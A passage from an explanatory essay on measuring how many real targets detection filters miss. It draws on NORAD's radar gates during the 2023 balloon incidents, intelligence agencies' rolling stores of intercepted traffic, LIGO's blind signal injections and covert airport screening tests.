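More usefully, Venable notes that operators can change the gates from their consoles. If they have intelligence that a balloon is coming, they can open the filter for one area and one day, which lets in much less clutter than leaving it open everywhere. But this depends on a warning, and Venable says the agencies track these balloons through the balloons' almost continuous satellite communications. If a balloon stored its data and didn't transmit, there might be no warning, and detection would depend heavily on the ordinary filter setting.

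### The cost of seeing slow objects

Dalton said only that the radar changes "may at least partly explain" the extra detections. VanHerck also mentioned the heightened alert, since operators will look harder for balloons after such an incident. Neither gave the number of tracks before and after the change. NORAD could separate the two effects by running the old and new settings on the same days of recorded radar data, a comparison CBP had failed to make for its scoring rules.

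More tracks led to more fighter launches, and the Lake Huron object shows how much work a single track could create. NORAD detected it over Canada on the afternoon of 11 February, about 70 miles north of the US border, and sent F-15s and a tanker aircraft from the west coast. The pilots had not found it by dark, and then the radar operators lost it. An intermittent contact appeared further east overnight, and VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but could not confirm it. The next day NORAD used F-16s, another tanker and a radar aircraft, while Canada sent two fighters and a tanker. Opening the gate had let operators see the object, but its echo was still too faint to follow reliably.

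VanHerck said that for years before the new settings, fighters had gone up after radar tracks that turned out to be birds or weather, or that nobody ever explained. While the first balloon was still in the air, NORAD launched Canadian and American fighters to search by eye for a second one on "speculation" alone (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

The pilots fired four missiles at the three later objects, because the first shot over Lake Huron missed. At the price Venable gives, more than $470,000 each, the missiles cost about $1.9 million, not counting the flights or the searches for debris. In the Yukon, the search area covered 3,000 square kilometres of snowy mountains. The target there may have been a 32-inch-wide balloon launched by a hobby club in Illinois. The balloon cost less than $100. It had been up for 124 days and was on its seventh trip around the world when the club lost contact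 with it near Alaska.

Biden said on 16 February that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers (Schogol, 2023, *How balloon encounters revealed gaps in NORAD’s warning system*). Later evidence supports this for the Lake Huron object. According to documents released in late 2024, wreckage from the shore contained a module that probably came from a seller of weather-monitoring equipment.

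If NORAD was looking for surveillance balloons, all three objects were almost certainly false alarms. But officials also gave the risk to airliners as a reason for shooting them down, and a balloon not used for surveillance could still be a hazard at 40,000 feet. Venable rejects that argument, saying the objects were nowhere near busy air routes. Venable also claims that the pilots could readily see they were harmless, but VanHerck told reporters that the objects were so small and slow that a pilot flying past could hardly describe them.

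A high rate of false alarms was predictable. Glesby and Lackenbauer report that NORAD now detects dozens of hobby and weather balloons every week. Two dozen a week would be about 7,500 in six years. Five Chinese flights are known from roughly the six years to February 2023, or one for every 1,500 harmless balloons. An auditor picking balloons at random from this traffic would have to identify about 4,500, more than three and a half years' worth, for a 95% chance of including a Chinese one. The true number of Chinese flights may be higher, but it would have to be far higher for shooting first to be a sensible way to identify a slow track.

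### What changed afterwards

The clearest change since 2023 is in how NORAD handles a slow object after it appears on the screen. Its staff now check hobbyists' tracking websites and contact balloon owners, so they can often identify a balloon without launching fighters. They still launch fighters sometimes, as in February 2024, when fighters intercepted a probable hobby balloon at 43,000 feet over Utah. NORAD and the FAA decided that it was no threat, and radar stations tracked it until it left US airspace.

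This makes it much easier to keep the gate open, but it adds a second filter. If staff dismiss any balloon that matches a hobbyist's published track, someone could disguise a surveillance balloon by publishing a hobbyist-style track for it. Occasional visual checks of balloons that staff have already matched to a track would help guard against this.

It is less clear how much radar data NORAD examines. In 2021 VanHerck said that his command had previously used only 2% of the data from radars in Canada and Alaska, and that Pathfinder was taking in all of it (GovCIO Media's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission with Rapid Distribution of Data*). Glesby and Lackenbauer say a matching figure, that up to 98% of raw radar data was not routinely analyzed, came from the briefing of 12 February 2023, but the transcript does not contain it. Most raw radar data is noise and clutter, so leaving 98% of it unanalyzed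 would not mean missing 98% of the objects in the sky.

Pathfinder's access to the full data evidently did not solve the problem, since NORAD still had to change its gates two years later. Lieutenant General Gregory Guillot, then deputy head of US Central Command, said in July 2023 that the software used data that radars discard as clutter. His command had used its algorithms to identify drones in the Middle East, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*. By August 2024 US Northern Command, which shares a commander with NORAD, was moving to the Maven Smart System to share live data with other commands (Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*), but wider sharing does not restore data that a radar filter has already removed.

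New radars may help more. By early 2023 Congress had funded four over-the-horizon radars, and Canada planned two. These radars are meant to spot cruise missiles and small drones far to the north, and software will have to sort their output too.

AARO came closest to regularly checking the returns that the filters removed. At the April 2023 hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Kirkpatrick whether anyone was capturing and processing the raw data. He replied that his office received unfiltered radar data and compared it with reports from pilots and other operators. It aimed to find signatures that software could recognise, and then recommend changes to the radars. He said people had identified some of the objects that fell outside the filters, but having people watch all the time was "just not cost effective".

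This re-screening is guided by sightings, which gives it a weakness that a random audit would not have. Most of AARO's reports concern objects between 15,000 and 25,000 feet, and Kirkpatrick's explanation was that many military aircraft fly there. The Chinese balloon flew more than twice as high, where there are few pilots to report anything. Software trained on the sightings would learn most about the altitudes people already watch.

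The data was also incomplete. Kirkpatrick told the senators that whether anyone saved the sensor data from a sighting had historically been "happenstance". The Joint Staff was about to order units to keep this data and send it to his office. That order would not cover a slow balloon that the gate had removed from the screen and no pilot had seen.

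## Signals intelligence: storing raw traffic for later searches

Agencies that intercept phone calls and internet traffic have to decide how much raw data to keep and for how long, because the traffic can fill their disks within days and most of it comes from people of no intelligence interest. The US military, by contrast, often left the saving of raw data from pilots' sightings to chance.

The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) makes the fullest public argument for keeping raw traffic. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. President Obama then asked whether software could let agencies collect only their targets' communications instead of collecting in bulk. The Council's committee of computer scientists, lawyers and former officials concluded that no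 software could fully replace bulk collection for answering questions about the past.

### A filter before the store, a query after it

An optical fibre carries many people's traffic mixed together, so software has to process all of it to find any one message. In the committee's model, the software first extracts usable items, such as emails or phone call records. A filter then compares each item with a description of what to keep, such as all calls from France to Yemen or all web searches containing "sarin". The software stores the matches and discards everything else within minutes or hours. Analysts later query the store and combine the results with other intelligence.

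An email can go unseen because the filter discarded it or because no query has returned it. A later search can find the email only if the filter kept it. A looser filter lets later searches find more, but it also keeps more strangers' messages.

The committee calls collection "bulk" if a significant share of the stored data concerns people who are not current targets. Obama's earlier directive treated collection as targeted if the agency used any selection criterion at all, even one as broad as "Syria".

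### The argument step by step

The argument for storing raw traffic starts from the fact that agencies identify some targets late. Police may learn a bomber's email address only after the explosion. Priorities also change, for example when a country without nuclear weapons starts trying to build them.

A new target's past messages may show who helped him, or contain mistakes he made before he learned to hide. In one of the National Research Council's hypothetical cases, an analyst looks at 18 days of calls by a Somali pirate, A, and then at the calls of B, whom A often phones. A third person, C, has spoken to both of them and to other known pirates, and may link two networks. In another case, a criminal abandons an email address, and the analyst finds the new one by looking for an address used to write to the same people.

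A filter can apply only the criteria it has when a message passes. If it keeps only known targets' traffic, it discards the earlier messages of anyone who becomes a target later. The committee concluded that "there is no technological magic", and no program can recover those messages afterwards.

Deleted messages cannot be searched later, so the argument for storing raw traffic depends on how often an old message matters and is unavailable elsewhere. The committee did not measure how often that happens. NSA supplied the types of case and told the committee that other types existed.

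Even the pirate case does not always require bulk collection. If A and B were already targets, a filter aimed at them would have kept their calls to C. An analyst would need bulk data only if all those calls took place before either man became a target. The committee found that the value of bulk data depends mainly on the investigation's context. If an agency has watched a group for years, its targeted records may be enough.

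The committee also said that bulk collection need not continue just because nothing fully replaces it, and it did not judge whether the intelligence was worth the loss of privacy. Even a bulk store does not hold everything. Obama's review group found that the NSA's domestic phone-records programme collected only a small percentage of the records that phone companies held.

### What could partly replace a bulk store

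Agencies can search the data they kept on earlier targets, because a new suspect may have written to one of them. They can also update the filter faster. Suppose a target calls an unknown person, who immediately calls somebody else. If the software adds the unknown person to its list within seconds, it will keep the second call, but it won't have that person's calls from last week.

Phone companies could keep the records and answer the government's queries. The history would last as long as the companies kept it, though the committee expected this to work less well than having the government store the records.

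Software could also profile likely targets and keep only the traffic that fits the profile. That would store fewer messages from uninvolved people, but the committee warned that it could resemble unacceptable profiling, for instance of males aged 15 to 30 who buy camping goods.

Another proposal is to work out who talks to whom, keep that network of contacts and delete the underlying records. The committee thought that some versions, which combine the network with other intelligence, were arguably more intrusive than storing raw data, because they build a picture of many people who are of no intelligence interest. They would also be harder to audit, since nobody could compare the software's conclusions with the original records.

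### Days of content, weeks of metadata

The leaked documents show that agencies used rolling stores as a compromise, with new data replacing the oldest. The agencies generally kept content for days and metadata for weeks. The metadata of a phone call includes the two numbers, the time and the duration, but not what anyone said.

The NSA's XKeyscore searches intercepted internet traffic. The Guardian's *XKeyscore* describes how analysts could search emails and browsing history without knowing a person's email address. They could not have done that if a filter had kept only traffic linked to known addresses. According to a leaked document quoted by The Register (2013), some sites received more than 20 terabytes a day and could store it for only 24 hours.

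Britain's equivalent of NSA is GCHQ, and its rolling store is Tempora. An internal GCHQ document gives its purpose as "to allow retrospective analysis".

The Washington Post reported in March 2014 that an NSA system called RETRO recorded every phone call in one foreign country and kept the audio for a month. Analysts listened to less than 1% of the calls, but each month they sent millions of clips to longer-term storage.

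| Store | Contents | Kept for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XKeyscore | Internet content | 3 to 5 days; 24 hours at some sites | The Register |
| XKeyscore | Metadata | 30 days | The Register |
| Pinwale (NSA) | Items flagged in XKeyscore | Up to 5 years | The Register |
| Tempora | Internet content | About 3 days | GCHQ |
| Tempora | Metadata | Up to 30 days | GCHQ |
| RETRO | Audio of phone calls | 30 days | The Washington Post |

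Agencies could keep phone audio longer because it takes up little space. At 13 kilobits a second, a common rate for mobile phones, a minute of speech needs about 100 kilobytes. A country with ten million minutes of calls a day would produce about one terabyte of audio daily, a twentieth of what XKeyscore's busiest sites took in.

### Which misses a rolling store can recover

A store that keeps messages for 30 days can recover a missed message only if someone learns within that time that the sender matters. If an analyst first hears of a phone number ten days after an important call, they could still use XKeyscore or Tempora to find out whom it called, but they would need RETRO to hear the conversation.

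The benefit of storing traffic for longer depends on how long agencies take to identify targets, and no public figures exist for that. Suppose agencies identify half of all new targets within 60 days of the relevant message, and each target not yet identified has the same chance of being identified each day. Storing traffic for *D* days then recovers a share of 1 − 2^(−*D*/60) of the relevant messages, which is 3% for three days, 29% for 30 days and 98% for a year. If identification typically takes several years, storing traffic for a month recovers almost nothing.

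Even within its three-day storage period, Tempora could not recover all traffic. According to The Guardian's *How does GCHQ's internet surveillance work?* (2013), GCHQ filtered out uninteresting traffic first and stored only the rest. Searching the stored traffic could find messages that analysts had overlooked, but not those the filter had wrongly removed. To check the filter, an auditor would need a sample of the traffic taken before filtering.

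Pinwale's longer retention period does not solve this problem either, because Pinwale, like Maven's training archive, mostly held items that someone had already flagged.

### Storage and analysts' time

Storage for a single site is probably affordable now. At 20 terabytes a day, five years of traffic comes to about 37 petabytes, roughly an eighth of the 290 petabytes NGA held in the cloud in 2025. Keeping everything on a country's main cables would take far more storage. SiliconANGLE (2013) quotes a report that GCHQ had attached probes to 200 cables, each able to carry 10 gigabits a second. At full capacity they would carry 21.6 petabytes a day, which would exceed NGA's total in less than two weeks. Cables seldom run full and GCHQ discarded some of the traffic, so the real volume was smaller.

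A random sample needs far less space. If an agency kept one message in 10,000 for five years, the sample would take up less than a fifth of one day's traffic. At a 20-terabyte site, it would fit on one large hard drive. An auditor could use it to estimate how much the filter misses, but it would be nearly useless for investigating a new suspect, since any particular message would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in it.

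People could never read everything in a full store. According to CBS News' *Leaked documents give new insight into NSA's searches*, XKeyscore captured nearly 42 billion records in one month of 2012, or about 1.4 billion a day. About 500 analysts worked on Tempora, according to an interview published by LSE. If that many people each checked a record every ten seconds for eight hours, they would check about 0.1% of XKeyscore's daily intake.

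Analysts therefore depend on queries, and a bigger store returns more results for each one. The committee accepted that more data may burden analysts and still not contain the message they need.

### The privacy objection

Civil-liberties groups object that a government that stores everyone's messages is carrying out mass surveillance, whatever it uses them for. The objection would still apply if the messages were stored only to check a filter, because the rejected messages come from people the software found no reason to watch.

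In *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, McKinney (2026), of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, makes a related complaint about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which US agencies collect the communications of targeted foreigners abroad without individual warrants. McKinney objects that this routinely sweeps in Americans' messages as well. A bulk store would contain many more messages from people nobody had targeted.

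The dispute is partly about when a privacy violation happens. The National Research Council describes one view on which it happens as soon as the agency captures a signal, and another on which software can briefly inspect a signal and find it irrelevant without violating privacy. On the first view, filtering is already wrong and storage makes it worse. On the second, a filter that quickly deletes irrelevant signals protects people, and archiving what it rejects removes that protection.

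The usual reply is that an agency can control how people use the data. The committee proposed an isolated store that analysts can reach only through software that checks each query against the rules and records it in a log nobody can alter. The agency could publish the rules and the software without revealing its targets. The NSA already used some automatic controls and had more than 300 people working on compliance.

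The committee knew of only about a dozen alleged cases of NSA staff using bulk data without authorisation to track partners or other people close to them. That number is somewhat reassuring, but it includes only the cases that someone discovered. Estimating how much misuse went undiscovered would require a random audit of the query log.

Controls also fail when the rules are unclear or the logs are incomplete. For several years, some NSA analysts searched domestic phone records without the required grounds for suspicion, because NSA and the surveillance court understood the word "archive" differently. Goitein (2026), in January testimony, criticised the FBI for failing to track all its searches of Section 702 data, which means the true number may be much higher than the known one.

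The committee acknowledged that the controls it discussed were aimed mainly at analysts, and that detecting abuse by people in authority requires several independent audits. A later government could also loosen the rules and gain access to years of old messages.

A random audit is hard to reconcile with access controls, which can be defended on the grounds that hardly anyone ever looks at an innocent person's messages. The audit requires a reviewer to read messages that no query returned, and nearly all of them will be innocent. An agency could reduce the intrusion by removing names, or by re-screening the store with new software and showing reviewers only the matches. Re-screening might recover some misses, but it would not give an elusion rate.

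### How much the stored data produced

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported on the NSA programme that stored domestic phone metadata in bulk. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In one case, the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack. President Obama's review group had reached a similar conclusion the month before.

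The result shows that a large archive can produce very little when it serves a narrow purpose. It does not show that old data is useless in general, because the store was incomplete and in 2012 fewer than 300 phone numbers or other identifiers met the standard for starting a search.

Congress then moved the records back to the phone companies, and this change tested one of the committee's partial substitutes. NSA shut the new programme down in 2019. In February 2020 the oversight board reported that the programme had cost $100 million over about four years and had produced two reports with information that the FBI did not already have, one of which led to an investigation.

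A British review was much more favourable. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined about 60 case studies in 2016 and found bulk interception vital, with no adequate alternative. Nearly half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on it. But bulk interception covers both messages that analysts picked out as they arrived and those they found later in stored traffic.

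Other figures also fail to isolate the value of storing raw traffic. NSA training manuals credited XKeyscore with helping to capture 300 terrorists before 2008, but did not separate finds in live traffic from finds in stored traffic. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's statement that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That programme collects from chosen targets, so the figure is weak evidence for the value of storing everyone else's traffic.

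Agencies could test the committee's argument more directly by comparing the date of each message that proved useful with the date its sender or recipient first became a target. If few of these messages were sent before that date, storing raw traffic for less time would lose little useful intelligence.

### Legal limits in 2026

The U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications* generally limits retention to five years. The limit covers private calls and messages that agencies collect without a court order or similar legal process, where they expect to pick up some Americans' communications. Seven exceptions allow an agency to keep a message for longer, for example if the agency has recognised foreign intelligence in it, if it is encrypted, or if everyone involved is believed to be foreign.

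Recognised intelligence is exempt from the five-year limit, so the limit applies mainly to messages whose value nobody has noticed, including any that the filter wrongly rejected. The exception for foreigners could still preserve much of the rejected traffic. Another exception covers "technical assurance or compliance purposes". The section does not define the phrase, but an agency might argue that it includes auditing a filter. The agency would then have to report access to the data to Congress every year.

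Section 702 has its own court-approved procedures. In 2014 the oversight board said NSA could keep most data collected under the programme for up to five years, and data taken directly from internet cables for up to two. The law expired on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue under a one-year court approval reported in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the likely end date. Congress had not settled whether to renew the law by mid-November.

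Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires agencies to destroy material from bulk interception once they no longer have legal grounds to keep it. The Act sets no fixed time limit, but under its code of practice agencies set maximum retention periods for each type of data, normally no longer than two years. The Act also lets the government require telecom companies to keep communications metadata for up to 12 months.

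Actual storage can be much shorter. In a case decided in 2021, the British government told the European Court of Human Rights that it ran two kinds of search on intercepted traffic. When it searched only for specific identifiers, such as a known email address, it discarded everything else immediately. When it ran more complex queries, it kept the unselected messages for a few days and then deleted them automatically. An auditor would have had only those few days to sample messages rejected by the complex searches, and could not have sampled any rejected by the simpler ones.

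## Planted signals: testing a pipeline with targets the testers know

Planted targets can test a filter even if the agency deletes everything the filter rejects. Physicists searching for gravitational waves have published an unusually full record of using this method, including the signals their software missed and the mistakes the testers made.

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from violent events such as the collision of two black holes. LIGO, which has detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, looks for them with lasers, as does Virgo, near Pisa in Italy. Each detector compares the lengths of two arms several kilometres long, because a passing wave stretches one relative to the other. Noise constantly has the same effect, so software searches the recordings and rejects almost everything. Until September 2015 nobody had directly detected a wave, so the physicists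 had no real cases on which to measure recall. CBP had the same problem with nuclear weapons in containers, but the physicists had a theory that predicted what the signal would look like.

### Moving a mirror to imitate a wave

To plant a signal, testers calculate how a particular collision would stretch the arms. Software converts the result into instructions for an actuator, a device that pushes the mirror at the end of one arm. LIGO originally used magnets for this, but since December 2015 it has used a second laser, whose light presses on the mirror. The detector's control system then reacts much as it would to a real wave, and the signal goes through all the usual recording and analysis.

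*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes the limits of the imitation. The laser is too weak to copy the high-frequency end of the signals from some neutron-star collisions. A sensor measures the light that bounces off the mirror, so the testers can compare the signal they planted with the one they intended.

Testers can add a signal much more easily in software than in the detector itself, by adding the calculated waveform to recorded data. For a drone camera, this would be like pasting a truck into stored video instead of driving one through the camera's view. The software method can't reveal a fault in the detector or recording system, but testers can repeat it as often as they like. Knee, Riles and Sun (2026), in *Spotlight searches for continuous gravitational waves triggered on radiometer candidates*, used about 562,000 software signals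 to measure how faint a wave their search could find, and only five signals made by moving the detector's mirrors. LIGO uses the mirror signals to check that the software ones are realistic.

### The envelope

In a blind injection, the people analysing the data don't know that the signal is fake. According to *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”* (Katsavounidis, 2021), three or four people planned and carried out each exercise and recorded what they had done in a secret "envelope". They could plant several signals or none, so analysts who found a strong signal could not assume it was a test. If the envelope was empty, their paper would go to the journal as written.

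The actuators left a trace among the roughly 200,000 data channels that each detector records. Anyone on the project could have looked for it, and only an honour code stopped them. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO physicists, wrote in Nautilus that even many senior managers did not know what the team had planted.

### September 2010

At 2:40 a.m. on 16 September 2010, an automatic text message woke Kanner, who was on call. Plots of the data showed a loud signal that rose in pitch, as theory predicts for two objects spiralling into each other. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for about half an hour, then sent its estimated position to robotic telescopes and to Swift, an X-ray telescope in orbit. The telescopes found no afterglow. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists called it the Big Dog.

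They spent the next six months trying to explain it away. To estimate how often noise alone would produce such a signal, they shifted each detector's recordings relative to the others' by several seconds or more. A real wave reaches all the detectors within a fraction of a second, so any match in the shifted data must be a coincidence. Repeating this with many shifts let them simulate far more observing time than they had. They concluded that noise would produce an equally strong candidate less than once in 7,000 years. For the 204 days of data in the search, that is a chance of about one in 12,500.

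That figure rules out chance, but someone with access to the actuators could still have planted the signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the teams found no sign of an instrument fault or a nearby disturbance, so the signal was either a real wave or a planted one.

On 14 March 2011, about 300 people met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. They voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce the first detection of gravitational waves. Jay Marx, LIGO's director, then opened an envelope and told them the signal had been planted as a test.

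The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged, but the testers had simulated a black hole and a neutron star. The analysts had also got the position in the sky wrong. LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* explains that both errors came from the testers' old software, which used an outdated model of the waveform and reversed the sign of the signal in one detector. Once the analysts allowed for this, they recovered the right answers. Without the envelope, nobody would have known whether the analysis or the planted signal was at fault, so a planted target needs its own quality check before anyone draws conclusions from a miss.

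### Signals that some programs missed

The Big Dog was a success for the search as a whole, but most of the programs that looked for it did badly. Hayama (2011), in the slides *Blind Injection Studies in LVC*, traces two outright misses to a burst of noise at Livingston nine seconds before the signal. The noise spoiled one program's estimate of the background, and a second program picked out the noise instead of the signal. When analysts directed that program to the time of the signal, it showed the signal clearly.

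A third program, which looks for short bursts of any shape, had flagged the signal within minutes. Its final analysis estimated that noise would produce such a signal once every 3.27 years, more often than the limit of once every eight years. Only the search that compared the data with calculated waveforms of merging stars detected the signal with confidence.

LIGO's blind tests in 2007 included a planted burst lasting about 12 milliseconds. Of three search programs, one passed it, one rejected it and the third was searching only higher frequencies. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) gives a false-alarm rate of once in 43 years. But the teams had run several searches, equivalent to 5.1 years of data, so the chance of at least one such false alarm was 1 − e^(−5.1/43), or about 11%. They neither claimed the event as a wave nor dismissed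 it. That counts as a hit if the test was only of the software, which passed the event to people, but not clearly if it was of the whole organisation, which could not decide.

The other 2007 signal imitated a black hole and a neutron star spiralling together. It arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the Livingston detector. LIGO flags such periods as unreliable and leaves them out of its main list of candidates, so the list did not include the planted signal. The analysts had planned to search the excluded periods next, but the organisers revealed the signal before they could. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo*, believe they would have pursued the signal and ruled out the shaking as its cause. That may be true, but they wrote it after learning the answer. The early reveal prevented the most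 important part of the test, which was to see whether they would recover the signal from the excluded data without knowing it had been planted.

These tests do not give a recall figure. For the run that included the Big Dog, the Gravitational Wave Open Science Center's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists six "blind injections and blind injection tests" but does not mark which were tests. The run also included another type of planted signal, a steady tone like that of a spinning neutron star, which lasted only 20 days. According to Hayama's slides, the standard search could not detect anything so brief, but a narrower follow-up search found it. Here too, the organisers had revealed the planted signal before the analysis was complete.

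### A forgotten plant

In 2026, a planted signal from 2007 fooled people who were not being tested. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, re-screened LIGO's recordings from 2005 to 2010 with modern software. The strongest candidate was a signal from 5 June 2007 that looked like two neutron stars merging. By the software's estimate, noise would produce a candidate this strong about once in 1.2 billion years. The programs used in 2007 could not have found it, because they required a matching signal in two detectors and only Livingston was running.

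A spike of noise at the moment of the merger made the team suspicious. They had already removed every planted signal on the public lists and checked LIGO's internal records for others. They then found the signal in the stored actuator data. Somebody had planted it and never listed it. The spike apparently occurred because they had cut the waveform off too early.

An artefact like that spike can bias a test in either direction. Software might learn to recognise the spike and so find planted signals more easily than real ones. A person might see the spike and reject a good candidate. Fong and colleagues say that would have been a mistake here, because the signal was in the data. A truck pasted into drone video could cause the same problem if its edges were too sharp or its shadow fell the wrong way.

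Forgotten planted signals are also a problem for anyone who keeps raw data for years. If testers add a simulated missile launcher to an archive and lose the record of it, an analyst who re-screens the archive later may report the launcher as real. LIGO could resolve its case only because it had kept both the recordings and the actuator data for almost two decades.

### Old explosions in new seismic data

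Groups that check for nuclear tests have also planted signals, using recordings of real explosions. NORSAR's *Site-Specific Threshold Monitoring (SSTM) applied to the Lop Nor test site* (2002) describes a trial of software that continuously monitors one place and calculates the largest event that could have happened there without standing out from the noise. The software alerts an analyst when that limit rises above a set level.

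The testers took recordings of four past events, scaled them down to magnitude 3.0 or 3.5, and added them to stored data from 10 September 2001. One was a Chinese nuclear test of magnitude 6.0, so scaling it to 3.0 meant dividing the size of its waves by 1,000. NORSAR calls all four events explosions, but two date from January 1999, more than two years after China's last announced test, so they may have been something else.

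The testers planted each of the four events twice, making eight signals. The software flagged six, and anyone who looked at the plot could see the other two. At a lower alert level it would have caught all eight, but it would have produced 10 to 15 alerts on the busiest days. That number is manageable for one test site, but not if the centre in Vienna had to handle as many for every square of the Earth's surface.

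The trial was somewhat too hard because the testers had no recordings of some events at some stations, so an explosion could appear in one station's data but be missing from its neighbour's. It may also have been too easy, because small explosions produce relatively more high-frequency waves than large ones, and a scaled-down recording of a large test does not quite match a real small one. The trial also included nothing as small as the magnitude 2.75 event that the United States says was a Chinese test in 2020.

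### Fake bombs at airport checkpoints

In covert tests at airports, a person carries a fake weapon through a working checkpoint. This tests the scanner, its software and the staff together, whereas the fake threat images that X-ray machines show to screeners test only the screeners' attention.

ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, a tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. A count of failures doesn't show whether the machine or the officer missed the item, so testers need to record the step at which each item got through.

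The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. Two years later ABC News asked a source familiar with a new round of tests whether the failure rate was 80%, and the source said that was "in the ballpark". If so, recall had risen from about 4% to about 20%. But the full results are secret, and the second round may have used different airports and tricks, so the improvement is uncertain. In 2019 GAO found that TSA had recorded nine security weaknesses since 2015, based on its own covert tests, and had formally resolved none of them.

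The testers worked for the same department as the screeners and may have known where the checkpoints were weak. Their results are probably more representative of a careful attacker than of a traveller who has forgotten a pistol in a bag.

Low recall at the checkpoint also doesn't translate directly into danger. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier says the most important changes since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know to fight back. A covert test stops at the checkpoint, so it measures neither. But stronger doors and passengers who fight back do little against a bomb, which some of the testers were carrying.

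### What 57 out of 60 means

Suppose testers plant 60 vehicles in drone video and the software passes 57 of them. Estimated recall is 57/60, or 95%, but the true figure could be higher or lower. One way to find the lower limit is to ask how bad the software could be and still miss three or fewer of the 60 with a probability of 2.5%. If it misses each target with probability *q*, the equation is

Σ C(60, *k*) *q*ᵏ (1 − *q*)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summing over *k* = 0 to 3,

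where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* targets out of 60. The solution is *q* = 0.139, so recall could be as low as 86%. The same reasoning applied to three or more misses gives an upper limit of 99%. The table applies the method to the tests above.

| Test | Found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented drone example | 57 of 60 | 95% | 86–99% |
| Mirror signals in Knee and colleagues' search | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28–99% |
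| Scaled-down events, NORSAR | 6 of 8 | 75% | 35–97% |
| US checkpoints, 2015 | 3 of 70 | 4% | 1–12% |

Planting targets requires far fewer clips than a random audit because testers don't have to wait for rare targets to turn up. In the earlier example, an auditor had to watch 139,000 rejected clips for a good chance of seeing even one missed target. Here, 60 half-minute clips are enough to show that recall is probably above 86%. Narrowing the margin to about two percentage points either way would take roughly 460 targets, which is still manageable in software but not with real trucks.

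The intervals depend on each planted target being an independent draw from the targets that matter. Planting 60 copies of one truck on one road is closer to running one test than 60, and a result from 60 different trucks still applies only to trucks.

### Targets nobody thought to plant

The five mirror signals in the 2026 search show how much recall depends on which signals the testers choose. Knee and colleagues were looking for steady waves from spinning neutron stars, which slow down as they age. The one signal they missed slowed about 17 times faster than the fastest rate the search covered. The search was working as designed and would miss that signal every time. The testers might well have reported 100% recall if they had chosen five stars that slowed more gradually, or zero if all five had slowed as fast as the one they missed.

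Real targets include kinds that no tester has thought of, and planting more of the familiar kinds does not show how often the software finds the unfamiliar ones. Suppose the software finds 95% of targets of the kinds the testers planted, but 30% of real targets are of other kinds. Overall recall could then be anywhere from about 67% (0.7 × 95%), if the software finds none of those other targets, to about 97%, if it finds all of them.

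Published military tests of this sort are hard to find, but *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, gives a good example of the problem. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a camera system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day they asked eight Marines to try to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

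A test with 60 walking Marines might have given a recall of 95%, which would have been correct for walking Marines. Letting people who wanted to beat the system choose the targets was a better test. It still doesn't give a recall figure for a battlefield, because nobody knows what share of enemy soldiers will hide in a box, but it quickly gives testers a list of targets to plant next time.

### False alerts, lost time and trust

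The Big Dog alert sent telescopes to look at a patch of sky where nothing had happened, which used up some observing time. A planted target that reaches military operators could do much more harm. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack from a training exercise appeared by mistake on NORAD's live warning screens. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

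One safeguard is to keep someone on duty who knows which signals are planted and can stop the response before anyone acts on them. The later that person steps in, the more of the system the test covers. LIGO could wait six months, but an air-defence test would probably have to end when an operator reports the track, which leaves the decision to launch fighters untested.

Secrecy also strains the people under test. Kanner and Weinstein recall swinging between exhilaration and exhaustion while they wondered whether the work was "all a big joke". They still think the secrecy was worthwhile, because it made both believers and doubters consider that they might be wrong about the signal. Katsavounidis is more cautious, noting that the exercises took a lot of staff time and delayed papers, and that the possibility of a fake may make analysts less keen to search. He suggests confining tests to a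 short period announced in advance and revealing the answer quickly, even if the findings are less complete.

I expect this loss of attention to matter more in a command post than in a laboratory, because an analyst who has seen ten fake launchers this month may assume the eleventh is fake too.

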